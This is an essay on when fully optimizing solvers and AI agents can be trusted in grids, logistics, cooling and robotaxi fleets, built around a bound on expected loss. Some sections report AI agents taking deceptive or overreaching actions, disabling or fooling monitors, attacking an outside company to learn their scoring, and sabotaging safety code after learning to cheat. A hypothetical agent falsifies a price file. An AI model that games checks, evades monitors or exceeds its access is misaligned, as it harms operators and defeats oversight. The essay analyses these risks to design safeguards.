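Individually safe steps can also add up to a bad outcome. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work mainly checks for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. A grid controller could stay within every limit all afternoon while draining the batteries needed for the evening peak. To prevent that, the monitor has to check whether enough stored energy remains for the evening.

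*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex architecture partly because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible. No design, test or proof can guarantee that a system will meet only situations its engineers anticipated. Simplex's monitor can help in an unexpected situation if it measures the danger directly. It can detect that a room is overheating whether the cause is a software error or a blocked pipe, but it can't detect smoke without a smoke sensor.

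### Grids and supply chains

Results from grids and supply chains are harder to find. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports progress on AC optimal power flow, a form of dispatch that includes voltage and reactive power. Google had trained a neural network to predict solutions without a conventional solver. At first, only 14% of the network's solutions were feasible. AlphaEvolve helped raise that to more than 88%, so fewer solutions needed repair afterwards.

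That is a large improvement, but a grid operator could not rely on the network alone. If 12% of its solutions were infeasible and the operator needed a new one every five minutes, about 35 a day would break a constraint. The operator would need to check every solution and have a solver ready to repair the infeasible ones.

Google DeepMind also says that FM Logistic made its routes 10.4% more efficient than solutions that were already heavily optimized, saving more than 15,000 km a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the routes had totalled about 145,000 km a year, so the trial was far smaller than UPS's routing system.

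ARIA's grid work is at an earlier stage. In a call for applications described in its *Funded projects*, ARIA sought users for its proposed gatekeeper AI in fields such as energy networks and telecommunications. One resulting project, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, aims to coordinate the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Great Britain expects to connect to its grid. The researchers want to use many learned controllers because a central solver can't practically dispatch so many devices. They say that a lack of safety guarantees prevents grid operators from adopting such methods.

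The project's key outputs in 2026 are a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within network limits and a demonstration that reinforcement learning could adjust the power use of AI data centres to help stabilise the grid's frequency. PSAL Oxford does not report savings or a live trial.

If many devices run the same learned controller, one mistake could affect all of them at once, a risk that a single cooling plant does not carry. A million car chargers that draw 7 kW each use 7,000 MW. Switching them all on or off together would change demand by more than four times the loss of generation that led to Britain's power cuts in 2019. A monitor inside each charger can protect that car and its wiring, but only the grid operator can see the combined effect.

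According to Ammann, ARIA's programme aims to make AI safe to use where people currently have to supervise it. If it succeeds, it would remove some of the human correction that has helped conventional solvers keep a clean record.

### Giving a narrow task to a general-purpose model

A company can ask a large language model only to choose the outputs of two power plants. The model still has information about the town, the regulator, the computers it runs on and the people who might replace it, so the argument from missing variables no longer applies.

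What the AI can affect depends on the access the company gives it. If a small program reads two numbers from the model's reply, checks that they are within limits and discards the rest, the model can affect no more than a dispatch solver can. It can affect much more if the company also lets it open files, run programs and use the internet to gather better data. The instruction "only dispatch the plants" tells the model what the company wants, but it doesn't prevent the model from doing anything else.

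The difference matters most when the task is hard or impossible. If the town council demands an impossibly cheap plan, an AI agent with access to the price file could make a plan look cheaper by changing the prices.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. So the more immediate danger in operations seems to be an agent that overreaches to finish its assigned task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a bounded evaluation attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them, according to METR's August report as summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into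 the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Monitoring such an agent is harder than monitoring a server room, where one temperature reading is enough to detect the danger. METR thought monitors could probably work by reading the agents' reasoning, since the most advanced models still reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks. Existing monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and agents could disable or fool them. In the server room, the main controller cannot reach the monitor. An operator who uses a general-purpose agent has to create that separation by denying the agent access to the monitor, the backup and its own permissions.

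### Narrow training can have broad effects

Fine-tuning a general-purpose model, which means training it further on examples of one task, can make it behave badly outside that task, even if the aim was to make the model narrow. In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of replies containing code with undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

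The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause it. The model seems to have learned something general from examples in which an assistant secretly harms the user.

Researchers at OpenAI later produced similar effects with incorrect advice on subjects such as health. They also found that a few hundred good examples could largely restore the model's behaviour, which suggests the damage is easy to repair once somebody notices it.

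An experiment at Anthropic in late 2025 is closer to operational use of AI because it involved optimization against a flawed score. The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by trying to sabotage code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other misbehavior.

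These experiments used bad examples or tasks that the researchers knew were easy to cheat on, so they don't show that fine-tuning on ordinary dispatch records would be harmful. But they add a reason to fix flawed checkers. A language model that learns to exploit its score may also behave worse in other tasks, whereas a cooling controller that exploits a faulty sensor gives bad commands only to the cooling plant, because its networks are used for nothing else.

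### Writing the model, replacing the solver or carrying out the plan

How far the record of conventional solvers applies to an AI system depends on the AI's job. An AI might write the mathematical model and leave a conventional solver to find the plan. For the town, it would turn a description of the plants into an objective and constraints. The solver's proofs would still apply, and its plan would still consist only of megawatts. The evidence about model exploitation would also apply. If the AI leaves out the river temperature, the solver will overload plant A, just as it would if an engineer had left it out.

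The good results of existing models transfer less well to models written by an AI. An AI may write a model in minutes, and a company may then be tempted to use it without the months of road tests that UPS needed. People can still read the model and test it on data from past days before they rely on it, much as Google tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule.

However, the AI shouldn't be free to rewrite the constraints whenever the solver finds no feasible plan, because the easiest repair is to delete the constraint that causes the difficulty. California's software did something similar in 2020, when it relaxed the requirement that supply equal demand.

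When an AI replaces the solver, as Google's power-flow network does, operators can still test its plans against the written constraints, and existing evidence about slack and safety margins still applies. But they lose the solver's proof that a plan is close to optimal. They can recover some of this assurance by calculating a lower bound separately, because an optimality gap is valid however the plan was produced.

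A learned optimizer has usually not found the best plan for its model, so more training may lead it to new plans with new faults. The argument that a faster exact solver has nothing new to exploit therefore does not apply to it. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so each day's controller differed slightly from the one they had tested the day before. For this reason, the checks have to run on every plan.

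When the AI also carries out the plan, the commands it can issue determine which evidence is relevant. If it can only change 12 cooling settings within fixed ranges, Google's trials are a useful precedent, especially for the automatic return to ordinary rules. If it can write messages, run programs or buy power, the record of conventional solvers provides very little evidence about what it might do. METR's findings about agents are more relevant, though most come from tasks unlike dispatch or routing.

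An AI that carries out its own plans also removes the pause in which a dispatcher or driver might notice a mistake. An airline could restore that pause by requiring someone to approve next month's roster before it takes effect. When a power grid needs a response within seconds, there is no time for approval, so an automatic monitor has to catch the mistake and a backup system has to take over.

One language model could do all of these jobs with different permissions. A company might start by letting it write routing models, then let it run the solver, and later let it send routes to drivers without review because checking them takes too long. The software would stay the same, but less of the evidence from conventional solvers would apply with each new permission.

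## Which features of a domain make full optimization tolerable?

A cooling controller with a poor model might leave a building too warm for a few minutes, while a national power dispatch program whose model is almost always right could still black out a country. To compare their risks, an operator has to combine the chance that the model fails with the damage that could follow.

### A bound on the expected loss

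Let $p$ be the probability that the model fails, meaning that a model gap or a mistake in the proof makes the guarantee untrue for the plan the optimizer has chosen. Let $S$ be the worst loss that the safety specification permits, and $D$ the worst loss that the optimizer's outputs can cause before someone intervenes. If the model holds, the loss is at most $S$. If it fails, the proof says nothing about the plan, but the loss is still at most $D$. The expected loss $E[L]$ therefore satisfies

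$$E[L] \le (1-p)\,S + p\,D.$$

The table applies this to one day at a parcel depot and one day on a national grid. All the inputs are invented. The depot delivers 15,000 parcels, and each late parcel costs £4.

| | Parcel router | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model fails, $p$ | 10% | 0.01% |
| Worst permitted loss, $S$ | £2,000 | £1m |
| Worst loss before intervention, $D$ | £60,000 | £10bn |
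| Bound on the expected loss | £7,800 | £2m |

The grid's model is a thousand times more reliable than the router's, yet model failure adds about £1m a day to the grid's bound and only £6,000 to the router's. These figures are averages. The loss on the worst day, $D$, is £60,000 at the depot and £10bn on the grid, and it matters more than the expected loss to someone worried about catastrophe.

$D$ is also easier to establish than $p$. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without a failure to show that $p$ is below 0.01%. Engineers can estimate $D$ by going through the list of things the program can do, if such a list exists.

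Safety engineers have used similar reasoning for systems with two protective channels, either of which can prevent an accident. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) considers a complicated channel backed by one so simple that it might be perfect. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) restate the result in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*: the chance that both channels fail when needed is at most the chance that the complicated one fails multiplied by the chance that the simple one is imperfect. If staff miss 1% of dangerous plans, and there is a 1% chance that an automatic limit behind them has a flaw, at most one dangerous plan in 10,000 should get past both.

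That calculation is too optimistic if the same doubts apply to both channels, a problem that *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* raises. Suppose an inspector thinks a company is equally likely to be careful, with both figures at 0.1%, or careless, with both at 1.9%. Each figure still averages 1%, but the chance that a dangerous plan gets through is almost twice as high, at up to 0.018%.

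### What hard optimization does to the bound

The probability $p$ refers to the plan that the optimizer chooses, so it depends on how the optimizer searches. Suppose the river in the two-plant town is too warm in 2% of weeks. In those weeks, a random plan overloads plant A one time in five, so random plans fail in 0.4% of all weeks. The optimal plan fails in every warm week, so $p$ is 2%, and an engineer who estimated it by testing random plans would get a figure five times too low.

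Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) found a similar effect in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard test collection, where small changes to the data could make an optimal plan severely violate its constraints. In 13 of the problems, data errors of just 0.01% created a real chance of violating some constraint by 50% or more, according to *Robust linear Optimization*, documentation from the solver vendor MOSEK.

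Such a small error can matter when a constraint concerns the difference between two large numbers. Suppose a tank must keep at least 2 tonnes in stock, and the plan is to receive 10,000 tonnes and send out 9,998. If the inflow is 0.01% lower than expected, only 1 tonne remains. The optimal plan leaves no room for that error because extra stock costs money.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then required the plans to remain feasible across a range of possible data. To their surprise, this worsened the objective almost not at all in these problems. This is good evidence for trying a margin before giving up strong search, although a margin may reduce performance much more for a grid or an airline.

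Hard optimization does not increase $D$ in the town, because the worst pair of outputs leaves the town without power until staff intervene, whether a solver or a tired dispatcher chose it. This holds only while the optimizer can't acquire new abilities or prevent people from intervening. A dispatch solver can't do either, but an AI agent that can spend money might be able to do both.

### How to measure the features

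Coverage of the state space, human coupling and the planning horizon mainly affect $p$. The state space is the set of situations the system can be in, and it is usually far larger than the data. Twelve settings with ten levels each have a trillion combinations, while a year of readings every five minutes contains about 105,000. The distance between the optimizer's chosen plans and the closest records is a better measure of coverage than the size of the state space. Engineers can run the optimizer on past days it has not seen, measure that distance and test the plans in a more detailed simulator. The share that fail gives a rough estimate of $p$ for optimized plans.

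A company can measure human coupling by introducing the plan at randomly chosen sites, as Gap did with its shift changes, and comparing people's behaviour with the model's prediction. If people can profit by misleading the optimizer, a better measure is how much someone could gain from the most profitable false bid or report, because a larger gain makes people more likely to look for it.

An operator can estimate the safe horizon by comparing old forecasts made an hour, a day and a week ahead with what happened, and finding the point at which the errors exceed the margin in the constraints. This is more practical than the safe-horizon formula in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which requires knowing the model's worst-case error.

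The other features affect $D$. Suppose $n$ sites fail together and each loses $r$ pounds an hour for the $t$ hours until someone intervenes. If each also suffers a loss $h$ that continues after the intervention, then

$$D = n\,(rt+h).$$

For the parcel depot, $n=1$, $h=0$ and the loss is £6,000 an hour over a ten-hour day. If dispatchers can notice bad routes and return to the previous day's routes within two hours, $D$ falls from £60,000 to £12,000 and the bound falls from £7,800 to £3,000, even though the model has not improved.

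Actuation scope sets $r$ and the kinds of harm that $h$ can include. Engineers can measure this scope by setting every output to its most harmful permitted value and searching for the worst combination that their model of harm can represent. They can't do this for a program that writes free text.

Drills can measure the time to intervene, from the start of a fault until the remedy takes effect. The slowest drills are more informative than the average, since a serious fault may come when staff are busy. Reversibility means how much of the loss people can undo and how long that takes. It ranges from a late parcel, which a depot can deliver the next morning, to a death, which is permanent.

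The value of $n$ depends on how many sites share software, data, sensors or suppliers. On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, slowed for a flooded road but did not stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators estimated that all 3,791 vehicles covered by the recall had the defect. All of them had received an interim software update by the end of 20 April. Sharing software let one defect affect the whole fleet, but it also let Waymo shorten $t$ for every car at once.

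### Perrow's two dimensions

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a scheme for sorting domains. Staff could have handled each of the four failures there separately, but the combination misled them, and more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains such accidents by two features. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads quickly, with little slack and few chances to delay the process or use a substitute.

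In the bound, interactive complexity raises $p$, and tight coupling raises $D$ because the damage spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow argued that accidents are rare but inevitable in systems with both features. Where such an accident could be catastrophic, he wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign the system.

The main criticism is that the terms are too vague to sort domains reliably. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, calls the concepts ill-defined and adds that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. Perrow himself wrote that avoidable mistakes caused the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl. His chart lists power grids as tightly coupled but "linear", meaning their interactions are easy to foresee. But the 2025 Iberian blackout, in which operators' remedies for one problem helped raise the voltage, seems to fit his description of interactive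 complexity better. However, Perrow cites researchers who measured both features in chemical plants and found support for the theory.

Perrow also explains why a dangerous system may have a clean record. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. The wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest homes had prevented a disaster each time. Actual losses may therefore stay far below $D$ for decades, and an operator can learn more by counting near misses than disasters.

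### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles list the conditions in which a system may operate, such as road type, weather, location and time of day. They call this list the operational design domain. It is more concrete than Perrow's scheme, because an engineer can check whether it is raining or whether the car is on a motorway. *Setting AI in context* (2022) notes that nobody guarantees any level of safety outside the domain.

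It is hard to show that the list is complete, and the standard definition doesn't explain how. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) points out that if a permissive description doesn't mention road types, the vehicle is allowed to use every type of road. The two-plant town has the same problem with river temperature, because a missing condition counts as permission.

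Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, compiled a long list of conditions for engineers to consider, including street festivals, farm animals and smashed insects on a sensor. They called the list "almost certainly incomplete". They were also concerned about how conditions combine. Twenty conditions with three possible values each can combine in about 3.5 billion ways, and a car that handles fog and roadworks separately may fail when it meets both at once.

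Koopman and Fratrik also warn against dismissing unlikely events in a large fleet. If each of 4,000 cars meets some situation once in ten years, the fleet meets it more than once a day. They therefore want a vehicle to recognise when it has left its domain and respond safely. This reduces $D$ even when the list is incomplete, but only if the vehicle's sensors can detect the condition missing from the list.

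### Comparing seven operations

The table rates how much concern each feature raises in seven operations. The ratings are judgements based on typical uses, and a different cargo or set of permissions could change them. Routing trucks that carry chlorine, for example, would have a wider scope than routing ordinary parcels.

| Operation | Poor coverage | Human coupling | Long horizon | Wide scope | Hard to reverse | Slow to intervene | Sites fail together |
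|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel routing | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Day-ahead unit commitment | Medium | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Crew rostering | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| School buses | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Cooling control in one building | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
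| Electricity trading | High | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Purchasing agent with a bank account | High | High | High | High | High | High | Medium |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading because $p$ multiplies $D$ in the bound. A small $D$ makes a fairly unreliable model tolerable, but when $D$ is enormous, a small $p$ is less reassuring because a slight error in estimating it changes the expected loss a great deal.

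Cooling control and parcel routing are the best candidates for full optimization. The model can be wrong in either domain, as Google and UPS discovered, but the harm is limited and staff or an automatic backup can end it. Fully optimizing unit commitment is tolerable only with safeguards outside the solver, including the N-1 criterion, reserves and people who watch for manipulation. Fully optimizing crew rostering is also tolerable if a regulator or the airline protects reserve crews and rest rules.

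School bus routing fails the test when a district changes too much at once, as Louisville did. Its coverage rating would improve if the district kept most routes the same each year. Electricity trading fails because opponents look for weaknesses and an automated program can place many bids before anyone notices a fault. The purchasing agent fails on nearly every feature. It can also buy new abilities, such as by renting computers or hiring people, so its owner can't calculate $D$ from a fixed list of outputs.

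### When an approved domain grows

One objection to such a table is that companies extend a system after it is approved. Waymo's robotaxis show how much an extension can change, although they do not follow plans that a solver has proved optimal. Waymo opened freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix to passengers in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". One of the company's engineering directors added that higher speeds make collisions more severe. The extension therefore raised both $p$ and $D$ in the bound.

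Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. In August it expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego. In November three of its cars entered a construction zone south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

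By the end of the month Waymo had issued two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company reported eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. It had no final fix, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, a good average over all driving can hide a serious weakness in one part of the domain.

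Regulators and companies can answer the objection by approving a list of conditions and outputs instead of a product. A new road type, a new kind of command or a large increase in the number of sites would then require a new estimate of $p$ and $D$. The increase in sites is the easiest of these changes to overlook. If 50 depots like the one in the example use the same faulty map, the bound on expected loss rises in proportion, from £7,800 to £390,000 a day, but the worst day would cost £3m because all the depots can fail at once.

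The procedure is simple, but commercial pressure works against it. A robotaxi company that can't use freeways has to offer slower or shorter trips, and every successful month makes the case for expansion look stronger. Someone who doesn't profit from the expansion therefore needs the power to withdraw approval, a power California's regulator has used.

### When separately safe optimizers meet

The bound treats everything outside one optimizer as fixed. Suppose ten shops each order 100 units a week from a supplier that can make 1,100. Each shop's purchasing agent may order up to 200 when deliveries run late, a limit that looked safe when the shop tested its agent alone. If one agent doubles its order, the supplier can still fill every order. If all ten do, they order 2,000 units and the supplier can deliver little more than half. Deliveries then fall further behind, which gives every agent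 a reason to keep ordering the permitted 200.

Waymo's cars had a similar problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for a reply. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment and later revised it to suit the larger fleet.

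When many systems rely on the same staff, the time to intervene depends on how many systems need help at once. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute from cars and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting and a new request takes 30 minutes to reach the front. A drill with one car would have shown a delay of seconds.

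Some of the robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the control system treats each car as independent.

The remedy is to calculate the bound for the whole group as well as for each member, which the operator of the shared resource is usually best placed to do. A grid operator can limit how many chargers switch on in the same minute, and a supplier can cap each customer's order during a shortage. Neither has to understand the software that places the requests.

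Another approach is to keep the systems from affecting each other. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only redundancy as a way to improve safety. Their example of deliberate decoupling is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, limits how aircraft pass between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. This spacing uses up airspace, so an optimizer that only maximizes traffic would move aircraft closer together.

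A failure in one connected system doesn't always spread to others. Many computers mishandled the date and failed when the year 2000 arrived, but Perrow notes that the failures stayed isolated. Years of repairs had helped, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people thought. The effect of adding many optimizers therefore has to be measured in each shared system, and can't be determined by testing units individually.

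### Choosing a remedy

A margin reduces $p$ when engineers know roughly what might go wrong and by how much, so reserve crews suit an airline and spare line capacity suits a grid. The margin also has to be the right kind, as Spain's voltage problem showed. No margin can make up for a purchasing agent's unlimited scope.

Human approval suits plans made well in advance, such as crew rosters and school bus timetables, if the people checking them include dispatchers or drivers who know what to look for. Approval also narrows what the purchasing agent can do on its own, but if the owner must approve only payments above £5,000, the agent could still empty a £1m account in 200 payments of £5,000. A daily limit of £20,000, enforced by the bank, would cap payments over an unattended three-day weekend at £60,000. The bank cannot cap what the agent promises to pay later, so the owner would also have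 to approve contracts.

People can't approve every bid in fast electricity trading, but they can set a maximum daily loss and a maximum position in advance, and a separate program can stop trading when either is reached. These limits narrow the trading system's scope and shorten the time needed to intervene. They protect the trading company, while protecting the grid still depends on the market's rules and the operator's own checks.

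Mild optimization mainly helps with poor coverage, because it can keep the optimizer close to plans people have already tried. If last year's bus routes were reliable, a district could choose among small variations on them. Louisville could not do this because it had too few drivers to run its old routes. A district in that position would do better to try the new timetable at a few schools first, even if that delays some of the savings.

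The bound also gives a rough estimate of what mild optimization is worth. If a milder plan lowers the chance of model failure by $\Delta p$, it lowers the bound by $\Delta p\,(D-S)$. At the parcel depot, cutting $p$ from 10% to 8% is worth up to £1,160 a day when bad routes last for ten hours, but at most £200 if dispatchers can replace the routes within two hours. If the milder routes cost an extra £500 a day in fuel and wages, the depot should use them in the first case and optimize fully in the second.
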